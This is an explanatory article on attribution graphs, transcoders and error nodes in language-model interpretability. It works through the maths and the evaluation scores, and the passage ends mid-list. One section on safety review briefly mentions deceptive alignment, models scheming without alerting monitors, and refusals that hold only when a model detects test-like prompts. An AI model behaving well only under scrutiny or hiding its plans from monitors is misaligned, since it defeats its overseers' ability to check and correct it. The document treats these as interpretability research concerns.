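# Error terms in attribution graphs and what the graphs show about the original model

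## What an attribution graph describes and what people want to conclude from it

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output for one input. Its nodes stand for pieces of the input text, internal units that often match concepts people can name, and candidate outputs. Its arrows show how strongly each node raises or lowers another's value. Attribution graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks' behavior by the computation inside them. They took their present form in work the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025.

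Researchers make an attribution graph by training a more readable substitute for parts of a language model and then tracing the substitute, so the graph describes the model only indirectly. The substitute differs from the model in many places, and researchers make up each difference with an "error node", a piece of computation that nobody can interpret. How much a graph reveals about the model depends on what the error nodes could contain, and on whether the model also takes the substitute's readable steps.

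### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, word fragments and punctuation) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer research model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model assigned "basketball" a probability of 65%.

For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a representation of that token alone. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the starting representation and the outputs of all earlier layers (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers call this running total the residual stream and say that layers "read" from it and "write" to it.

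The model's layers are either attention layers, which move information between token positions, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which transform the information at each position separately. In the example, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "of", which by itself has no connection to basketball, so attention layers have to move any information about Michael Jordan to that position. Factual recall often seems to happen in MLP layers, and this would include the step from Jordan to his sport.

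It is hard to understand an MLP layer by finding out what each of its thousands of neurons responds to. Neurons are often active, so it is difficult to tell when one matters, and many are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to represent each concept separately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", suggests that the contrast between unreadable neurons and their readable substitutes may also be overstated.

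### From transcoders to attribution graphs

To deal with polysemantic neurons, researchers trained a second network whose units, called features, represent the model's activity. A feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name, such as a surname or a sport. The most common network of this kind, the sparse autoencoder, represents the activity at a single point in the model.

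*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why it is hard to trace circuits through MLP layers with sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder feature is spread over many neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so the link between a feature before the layer and a feature after it changes from input to input. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether, on another input, a feature for English surnames would activate the same later feature, or whether the Polish feature could fire without any effect.

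Their remedy was the transcoder, which others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, with only a few transcoder features active at a time. The strength of a direct connection between two transcoder features then splits into a part set by the trained weights, which is the same for every input, and the activity of the earlier feature on the current input. Transcoder features did not seem harder to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, the researchers could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the sparse autoencoder. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*.

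Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built on both. Dunefsky and colleagues had used per-layer transcoders, which read and write at only one layer. Ameisen's team trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains an analyst has to follow. The team also added error nodes to the graph. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using a transcoder with 30 million features.

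Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to use transcoders to make claims about all inputs at once. Ameisen and colleagues later found the all-input connections hard to interpret, partly because two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them, and they mostly studied one prompt at a time. They describe their graphs as only locally valid.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) then released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that draws the graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. People can also make the graphs on the website Neuronpedia without writing code. *CLT-Forge* (2026), also open source, covers the more computationally demanding step of training cross-layer transcoders, and reports training one for a model of about a billion parameters in 17 hours on a single eight-GPU machine. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic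 publishes this research, extended the approach to attention layers.

### The original model and its two substitutes

Much confusion about attribution graphs comes from crediting one model with a property of another. Three are in play.

| | In place of the MLP layers | Attention patterns and normalisation (a rescaling step) | Inputs it can run on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | its own MLP layers | computed afresh | any | the behaviour to explain |
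| Replacement model | transcoders alone | computed afresh | any | often differs from the original's |
| Local replacement model | transcoders plus recorded errors | frozen at the original's values | one prompt | identical to the original's |

Nothing corrects the replacement model's mistakes, so those made in each layer pass into the next. With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy continuations did not inflate the figure.

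The local replacement model matches the original exactly only because the software corrects the transcoder's errors. The software runs the original model on the prompt, records the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the true MLP output at every layer and token position, and adds that difference back. With this correction, even a transcoder with random weights would produce an exact match, though its errors would be larger. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that the match is guaranteed only for that prompt, because the recorded differences are specific to it.

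The statement that a model with transcoders "reproduces the original's output" can mean that the outputs were measured to match on half of a set of prompts, or that they match by construction, which gives no information about mechanism. An attribution graph depicts the local replacement model, whose output matches by construction. Ameisen and colleagues say that this exact match does not guarantee the same mechanisms. They compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* sets a stricter standard, that the replacement model should explain the behaviour without any errors added back and respond to perturbations as the original does.

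### The graph for the Michael Jordan prompt

In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the prompt's tokens are the starting points and the candidate next tokens are the end points. The features that were active on the prompt lie between them, each at one layer and one token position. An edge gives the direct, linear effect of one node on another. Even after software removes the least influential nodes, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore grouped features with related roles into supernodes, which an analyst treats as single units.

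The graph has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through features for sport and for saying the name of a sport, which raise the scores of "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other starts at the name and runs through features for basketball, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". A few groups, including the one for Michael Jordan, also connect directly to the output through attention alone. The group labels are only approximate. The Michael Jordan group includes features for other celebrities, and one feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

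To check this account, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the score for "basketball" but a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle also had a large effect.

This two-path diagram contains no error nodes. The full graph has one for each token position and layer, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so an eight-token prompt would produce 136 error nodes before pruning. An error node at the token "Jordan", halfway up, can feed the basketball features above it just as a feature can, but no edges lead into it; Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". Anyone who traces back from "basketball"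 to this node therefore has to stop there. The node may hold more information about basketball, something about Jordan's fame, or nothing of interest, and the graph doesn't show which.

### Three claims about the original model

An analyst may want to use this graph to claim that a particular mechanism operates on this prompt. The claim would be that when the 18-layer model completed the sentence, features for Michael Jordan switched on features for basketball, which raised the score of "basketball". The graph suggests this mechanism, and the interventions support it. Error nodes elsewhere in the graph do not refute the claim, since a real mechanism can be only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as "existence proofs" that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts.

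A separate claim is that the model used no other relevant mechanism, such as recalling a memorised sentence about Jordan. If the transcoder failed to capture such a mechanism, the graph would include its effect only in the error nodes, which can't be interpreted. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues warn that graphs may miss important mechanisms when a large share of the flow starts in error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues faced this problem when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they investigated. For the rest, they say that the model may not have planned or that the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word.

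The most ambitious claim is that the mechanism governs prompts nobody has traced, such as the same sentence about another athlete or in another language. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues traced a Spanish version, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", in the open model Gemma-2 2B. They found basketball features alongside a separate group for Spanish, and when they suppressed the Spanish group, the model continued in English. This result is encouraging, but it required a new graph, in a different model. They add that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs of single inputs into an account of a whole task. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their mechanisms extend beyond the cases they traced, but say they cannot guarantee it.

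A safety reviewer deciding whether a model is fit for release can use the modest claim when the graph reveals a harmful mechanism. One such mechanism, traced on one prompt and confirmed by intervention, may be reason enough to hold the model back. More often, the model has behaved well in tests and the reviewer wants to know whether it will continue to. Barez and colleagues argue that the standard behavioural safeguards are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under scrutiny while pursuing other aims. Hanna and Ameisen raise a related worry that a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting outside monitors.

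Suppose a model refuses to help with an attack, and its graph shows features for harmful requests feeding into features for refusal. A reviewer still needs to rule out other causes, such as a feature that detects test-like prompts, because a refusal that depends on that feature would disappear outside the test. The reviewer also needs to know that the same mechanism will work on the requests users send after release, and researchers can trace only a tiny share of those. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried to trace, and the cases they published are the successes.

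## Building the substitute for one prompt, and where its error terms come from

Researchers train a transcoder once, on billions of tokens of text, and then adapt it to each prompt they want to trace. The trained transcoder's predictions differ from the true MLP outputs, so the adaptation corrects the difference for that prompt, using values recorded from the original model. The equations below follow Ameisen and colleagues, who used cross-layer transcoders.

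### Training the transcoder

At each layer $\ell$, and separately at each token position, the transcoder reads the residual stream $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ and computes a list of feature activations $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ belongs to one feature. Multiplying the row by the residual stream gives the feature's pre-activation, a number that is large when the stream points in the direction the feature responds to. JumpReLU sets this number to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

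Active features then contribute to the predicted MLP outputs through decoder matrices. If $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ is the true output of the MLP at layer $\ell$, the transcoder's prediction of it is

$$\mathbf{\hat{y}}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{1 \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{1} + W_{dec}^{2 \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{2} + \dots + W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$$

A feature at layer 3 has one decoder vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on up to the last layer. The prediction for layer 10 therefore adds up contributions from features at layers 1 to 10, and any error at layer 10 is what those contributions together leave out. In a per-layer transcoder, only the features at layer 10 would contribute. Some transcoders, including those in *CLT-Forge*, also add constant bias vectors to both equations.

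Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to minimise the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between prediction and truth, added up over the layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\mathbf{\hat{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\right\|^2$$

The sparsity loss penalises activity:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

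Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are hyperparameters. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so switching a feature on adds to the loss, but strengthening an already strong feature adds almost nothing. The penalty therefore approximates a count of the active features.

The two losses conflict. A transcoder that could use every feature on every token could predict the MLP outputs more accurately, but nobody could interpret the result, so researchers accept some error to keep the number of active features small. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% (a perfect transcoder would score zero). The Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder had 235 features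 active on an average token and an error of 21.7%. Transcoders trained with *CLT-Forge* on two small open models explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Limited size also contributes to the error, because even the largest of these transcoders has too few features to give one to every concept the model might represent.

### Swapping the layers and recording the errors

The replacement model runs like the original until it reaches an MLP layer. There the software computes that layer's features from the residual stream and overwrites the MLP's output with $\mathbf{\hat{y}}^{\ell}$. Attention layers work as usual. However, the transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations, and after a few MLP outputs have been replaced, the residual stream may no longer resemble them.

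To build the local replacement model for a prompt $p$, the software first runs the original model on $p$. It keeps the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs from that run, and uses each to set part of the replacement model.

An attention pattern is a set of weights that determines how much each token position takes from itself and from earlier positions. The original model computes these weights nonlinearly from the residual stream. Once the software fixes them at their recorded values, an attention layer only multiplies vectors by constant matrices and adds the results. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, and fixing this denominator makes that step linear too. The resulting graph can show what information attention moved between positions, but not why the model moved it.

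The true MLP outputs supply the error terms. For layer $\ell$ and token position $c$, the error is

$$\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_{c}^{\ell}(p) = \mathbf{y}_{c}^{\ell}(p) - \mathbf{\hat{y}}_{c}^{\ell}(p)$$

Each error term is a vector with as many entries as the residual stream, and the software adds it to the transcoder's prediction at the same layer and position. Ameisen and colleagues call the errors "bias-like" because each one contributes a fixed amount whatever the rest of the network does, as the bias of an artificial neuron does.

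### Why the match is exact

It takes only a few lines to prove that the local replacement model reproduces the original on $p$. Both models start from the same token embeddings. Suppose that the residual stream is still the same in both when it enters layer $\ell$. The frozen attention then gives the same result as the original attention, the transcoder makes the same prediction $\mathbf{\hat{y}}$ that it made when the software recorded the error, and the corrected output is

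$$\mathbf{\hat{y}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{\hat{y}} + (\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{\hat{y}}) = \mathbf{y}$$

The residual stream is therefore also the same when it enters layer $\ell+1$, and the argument repeats up to the output.

The prediction $\mathbf{\hat{y}}$ cancels when the error is added, so even a poor transcoder gives an exact match. If the transcoder always returned zero, each error would equal the entire MLP output. The substitute would still match the original model, but its graph would contain tokens, error nodes and outputs with no features between them to explain what the MLP layers do.

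A good transcoder differs from a useless one in how much it leaves for the error terms to make up, and the graph shows that amount. Lindsey and colleagues say they include error nodes to get a more precise sense of how incomplete their explanations are.

### Computing the edges

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds. The path from one feature's output to a later feature's input involves only multiplication and addition, so the earlier feature's direct effect on the later one is a single well-defined number.

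Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source feature $s$, at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, to a target feature $t$, at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}^{\blacktriangledown}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The formula carries the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ forward to where $t$ reads, and measures how far it points in the direction $t$ responds to. It sums the results over every layer at which $s$ writes before $t$ reads, then multiplies the sum by $a_s$, the activity of $s$ on this prompt.

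The matrix $J$ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the change in the residual stream at the later place for a small change at the earlier one. The triangle stands for "stop-gradient": the software treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants when it takes the derivatives. Holding the MLP outputs constant excludes any influence that passes through a third feature, so each edge represents only direct influence. The graph represents indirect influence as a path of several edges.

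After these exclusions, a vector can still travel straight along the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or through attention heads, each of which scales it by an attention weight and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. $J$ is the sum over all these routes. Because the attention weights come from $p$, part of $w_{s \to t}$ is also specific to $p$. Dunefsky and colleagues separate each connection into a fixed weight and a varying activity, but that separation therefore holds cleanly only for the route along the residual stream.

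For an error node at layer $\ell$ and position $c$, the error vector takes the place of the activity and the decoder:

$$A_{\varepsilon \to t} = \left(\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_{c}^{\ell}\right)^{T} J_{c,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}^{\blacktriangledown}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Edges from token embeddings have the same form. Error nodes have no incoming edges because no step inside the local replacement model computes the errors. The software obtained each error by subtracting one recorded vector from another.

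The software runs one backward pass for each target. It starts from the target's encoder vector, works back through the frozen model, and computes the direct effect of every earlier node on the target. For a candidate output token, it starts instead from the vector the model uses to score that token, minus the average of those vectors over the vocabulary. Hanna and Ameisen traced back from at most the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt, which took seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

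### Adding up a feature's inputs

The residual stream that a feature reads is a sum of token embeddings and MLP outputs, some of them carried over from other positions by frozen attention. In the local replacement model each MLP output is itself a sum of feature contributions and one error. Multiplying the whole sum by the encoder vector of $t$ gives its pre-activation, $h_t$:

$$h_t = \sum_{\text{tokens}} A_{s \to t} + \sum_{\text{features}} A_{s \to t} + \sum_{\text{errors}} A_{s \to t}$$

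The incoming edges add up to the pre-activation with no remainder, unless the transcoders have biases, in which case a constant is left over. (Ameisen and colleagues print the sum with $w$ in place of $A$, but they describe it as the sum of the incoming edges, which is $A$.) *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the same construction to image generators and writes this constant out. Its edges add up to the pre-activation minus a fixed term, which contains the biases and everything else that does not depend on the input, except the MLP errors. The paper decomposes the pre-activation rather than the activation because only the pre-activation is additive. The pre-activation also remains informative when a feature falls short of its threshold and its activation is zero.

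Suppose, with invented numbers, that a basketball feature in the Michael Jordan graph has a pre-activation of 4.0. Features for Michael Jordan contribute 2.5, tokens 0.5 and error nodes 1.0. An analyst can tell exactly how much the error nodes contributed, but not what their contribution represents. That contribution may also determine whether the feature activates at all. If the threshold is 3.5, the features and tokens, which total 3.0, would not have activated it alone, so the path from Jordan to basketball depends on an input the analyst can't interpret.

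Hanna and colleagues call these edge weights exact, given the frozen quantities, and that is correct for the local replacement model. But the original model's MLP layers may not respond to the same inputs in the same proportions, and the sum would be correct even if they didn't.

### A constant in place of a function

The original model's MLP layers compute their outputs afresh for every input, so the part the transcoder misses also depends on the input. For a single layer with input $x$, this error is $\varepsilon(x) = y(x) - \hat{y}(x)$, where $y$ is the MLP's output and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's. The local replacement model stores only $\varepsilon(p)$, the error on the traced input $p$. On any other input $x$, the layer's output is wrong by $\varepsilon(p) - \varepsilon(x)$.

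A layer with one number going in and one coming out is enough to show the effect. Let the true layer be

$$y(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$$

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let the transcoder be $\hat{y}(x) = \text{ReLU}(x)$. It has captured one of the layer's two units and missed a weaker one, which switches on above 2. An analyst traces the input $x = 3$. The true output is 3.5, the transcoder predicts 3, and the software stores an error of 0.5. The local model is then $\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$.

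| Input | True layer | Transcoder alone | Error needed for a match | Local model (error fixed at 0.5) | Local model minus true layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 (traced) | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −1 |

At $x = 1$, the missing unit is off and the transcoder alone would give the correct output, so adding the stored error makes the output wrong. At $x = 5$, the missing unit contributes 1.5, three times the stored error.

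The graph for $x = 3$ would show a contribution of 3 from the feature and 0.5 from the error node. It would look the same if the true layer were $\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$, in which case the local model would be right on every input, or if the missing 0.5 came from a unit that responds only to inputs very close to 3. These layers behave differently on almost every other input, so a small error on one prompt doesn't show that the error will be small, or even similar, on the next.

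In a language model the same thing happens at every layer and token position, with vectors in place of numbers. Changing a single word can change the residual stream and all the errors at that position and every later one. If the new prompt has a different number of tokens, the old errors don't match its token positions. The old attention patterns don't fit the new prompt either, which is the other reason Lindsey and colleagues give for calling the model "local".

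Fixed errors matter even if the prompt stays the same. If an analyst suppresses the Michael Jordan features inside the local replacement model, later features can respond, but the errors at later layers keep their recorded values. In the original model, all of the later MLP layers' computation could respond to the change, including the part that the transcoder misses. If that part also depends on information about Michael Jordan, the errors in the local replacement model will still reflect that information after the features are suppressed.

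### The comparison with a Taylor approximation

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation. The comparison is a useful warning about other prompts, but it makes the model seem better than it is in one respect.

A first-order Taylor approximation copies both the value and the slope of a function at the chosen point, so it stays close for small steps. The local replacement model copies only the value and gets its slope from the transcoder. In the scalar example, the true layer has a slope of 1.5 at $x = 3$ and the local model has a slope of 1. At $x = 3.1$, the true layer gives 3.65 and the local model gives 3.6. At $x = 5$, the local model is off by 1. The Taylor approximation at $x = 3$, which is $3.5 + 1.5(x - 3)$, is exact at both 3.1 and 5. Taylor approximations of smooth functions also have standard error bounds, whereas bounding the local replacement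 model's error over many inputs requires a separate analysis.

The slope matters on the traced prompt too, because it determines which inputs an output is attributed to. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a note presented as very preliminary, gives an example of wrong attribution. The layer returns the absolute value of each number in a list, so each output depends on only one input. When one particular list appeared often enough in the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole list. On that list, the transcoder's Jacobian made each output depend on other inputs as well, which have no effect on it in the true layer. An attribution graph built from such a transcoder for that list would trace an output back to the wrong inputs. The stored error would not correct this, because it restores the layer's output without changing the transcoder's derivatives.

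## Measuring how much of the computation the graph accounts for

The error terms guarantee an exact match on the traced prompt, so researchers need other ways to judge how good a transcoder is. They commonly use four measures.

| Measure | Where researchers take it | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | the transcoder, run on the original model's activations | How far is the prediction from the true MLP output, on average? |
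| Next-token agreement | the replacement model, with no errors added back | How often does the substitute alone pick the original's most likely token? |
| Replacement score | the graph for one prompt | How much of the influence on the output traces back to input tokens without ending at an error node? |
| Completeness score | the graph for one prompt | How much of an influential node's input comes from tokens and features, on average? |

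### Reconstruction error and next-token agreement

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, define normalised reconstruction error as

$$\text{nMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{\hat{y}}\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{y}\|^2\right]}$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the true activity, $\mathbf{\hat{y}}$ is the reconstruction and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many examples. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and a network that always returned zero would score 1. The errors that Ameisen and colleagues report, about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, are averages over layers.

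Mazur and colleagues divide the mean squared error by the variance of the true output rather than by its mean square. The choice matters when the output has a large constant part. For example, if a layer's output is a single number with an average of 3 and a variance of 1, its mean square is 10, so a mean squared error of 0.5 is 5% of the mean square but 50% of the variance.

Reconstruction error also weights every part of the error vector equally, regardless of how it affects later layers. A large error may point in a direction that no later feature responds to, and a small one may change whether a feature passes its threshold.

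Next-token agreement takes the later layers into account. Ameisen and colleagues call it a "hard" evaluation, since one error anywhere can badly degrade the result. Their figure of 50% for the 18-layer model would probably be higher on ordinary text, because they filtered out easy continuations. But the filter also removed every prompt that the original model got wrong, so the figure doesn't show whether the substitute repeats the original's mistakes. Agreement also depends only on the top token. A substitute that gave "basketball" a probability of 30% would count as agreeing with an original that gave it 65%, as long as the substitute gave no other token a higher probability.

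Reconstruction error and output agreement can diverge. Both measure a transcoder's average performance, so an analyst studying a single graph needs a measure for that graph.

### From direct effects to total influence

The edges of an attribution graph represent only direct effects. An error node with no edge to the output may still affect it strongly through intermediate features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute each node's influence on the output along all paths.

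The calculation first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value, then divides the edges into each node by their sum, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The results go into a matrix $A$, with a row for each target node and a column for each source node. For example, the entry in the row for a basketball feature and the column for a Michael Jordan feature is the share of the basketball feature's input that comes from the Michael Jordan feature. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros.

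The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Matrix multiplication adds up these products: an entry of $A^2$ is the total strength of all two-edge paths between two nodes, an entry of $A^3$ covers the three-edge paths, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum over all lengths:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

Edges always run forward through the model, so no path can loop, and the powers of $A$ become zero beyond the longest path. This gives a shortcut. In the product

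$$(I - A)(I + A + A^2 + \dots) = I$$

every term except the identity matrix $I$ cancels. The second bracket is $I + B$, so $I + B$ is the inverse of $I - A$, and

$$B = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Ameisen and colleagues compute each node's influence on the output by averaging the rows of $B$ that belong to output tokens, weighted by each token's probability. (The pseudocode in their appendix multiplies $B$ by these probabilities on the right, but they belong on the left. With targets as rows, multiplying on the right would give zero for every node, because output nodes have no outgoing edges.) The *circuit-tracer* library of Hanna and colleagues starts from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

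### Both scores on a small graph

Consider a graph with one input token, "Jordan", and one output, "basketball". Between them are a feature $f_1$ for Michael Jordan and a feature $f_2$ for basketball. The numbers are invented. After normalisation:

- $f_1$ takes 0.8 of its input from the token and 0.2 from error nodes.
- $f_2$ takes 0.6 from $f_1$ and 0.4 from error nodes.
- The output takes 0.3 from $f_1$, 0.5 from $f_2$ and 0.2 from error nodes.

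A real graph has a separate error node for each layer and position, but a single column can hold their total here. With the nodes in the order token, errors, $f_1$, $f_2$, output, the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row of each power gives the influence on the output by path length:

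| Paths to the output | From the token | From errors | From $f_1$ | From $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge ($A$) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Two edges ($A^2$) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Three edges ($A^3$) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| All paths ($B$) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The replacement score is the token's total influence, 0.48. Half of it comes through $f_1$ alone ($0.8 \times 0.3$) and half through $f_1$ and then $f_2$ ($0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5$). The remaining 0.52 comes from error nodes. In any such graph, the token and error totals add to 1 because all the other nodes pass all of their influence back to their inputs.

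Der and colleagues describe the replacement score as the fraction of paths from input tokens to outputs that run entirely through features. Taken literally, this fraction would always be 100%, because error nodes have no inputs, so no path from a token can pass through one. The denominator has to include the paths that start at error nodes as well.

The completeness score gives what Ameisen and colleagues call "partial credit". It takes the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, and averages these shares with each node weighted by its influence. The output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.8, $f_2$ has a weight of 0.5 and a share of 0.6, and $f_1$ has a weight of 0.6 and a share of 0.8:

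$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.5 + 0.6} = \frac{1.58}{2.1} \approx 0.75$$

This calculation leaves out the token and the error nodes, which have no inputs to explain. A program that computed one minus the error share for every row of $A$ would include them and count each as fully explained, because its row has no error share. The same graph would then have a completeness of $2.58/3.1$, or about 0.83. Counting an error node as fully explained would be odd, but someone could easily write the code that way without noticing. Completeness scores from different programs are comparable only if the programs count the same nodes.

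### Why the two scores differ

Imagine tracing backwards from the output at random, choosing each source with a probability equal to its share. The trace stops when it reaches a token or an error node. The replacement score $R$ is the chance that it stops at a token. The completeness score $C$, counting only nodes with inputs, is the average chance of avoiding an error at each step. If $S$ is the average number of steps, then

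$$1 - C = \frac{1 - R}{S}$$

In the small graph, $S$ is 2.1, and $0.52/2.1$ is about 0.25, which matches a completeness of 0.75. Because a trace may meet an error at each step, a graph with long paths can have high completeness but a low replacement score.

For example, Ameisen and colleagues published scores for the 18-layer model on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features, the replacement score was 0.61 and completeness was 0.80. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78.

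By the formula above, the average trace took about 2.0 steps in the cross-layer graph ($0.39/0.20$) and 2.9 in the per-layer graph ($0.63/0.22$). The share left unexplained at each step was almost the same in both graphs, but traces in the per-layer graph took more steps and so reached an error more often. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar gap on another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, where the average path from token to output was 2.3 edges long in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one.

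Judging from the scores, completeness was probably calculated using only nodes with inputs. If it had also included tokens and error nodes, the scores would imply that the average trace in the cross-layer graph was only about one step long, with almost no influence passing through features.

### Published figures

The scores of 0.61 and 0.37 are sometimes useful as a rough guide, but they come from a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts, filtered in the same way as for next-token agreement. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the average scores most. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

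| Source | Original model | Substitute | Prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | cross-layer, 10 million features | one ("telephone") | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | per-layer, 10 million features | one ("telephone") | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | cross-layer | overall figures | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
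| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 | cross-layer | one ('The opposite of "large" is') | 0.77 | not given |

The 2026 figures from *CLT-Forge* are much higher than the 2025 ones, although its transcoders leave 20 to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The higher figures don't show that these transcoders capture their models better than Anthropic's transcoder captured the 18-layer model, because the original models and the prompts are different. "The opposite of 'large' is" is easy to complete, whereas Ameisen and colleagues filtered out easy continuations for their averages. *CLT-Forge* also computes its graphs with *circuit-tracer*, so the definition of completeness may differ too.

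Der and colleagues applied both scores to a different kind of substitute. They worked with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and trained sparse autoencoders to represent whole turns of a conversation. They compared three designs on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns:

- A turn-averaged autoencoder learned to reconstruct the average activity over a turn.
- A per-token autoencoder learned to reconstruct the activity at each token, as usual.
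- A nested autoencoder used some of its features for the turn's average and all of them for single tokens.

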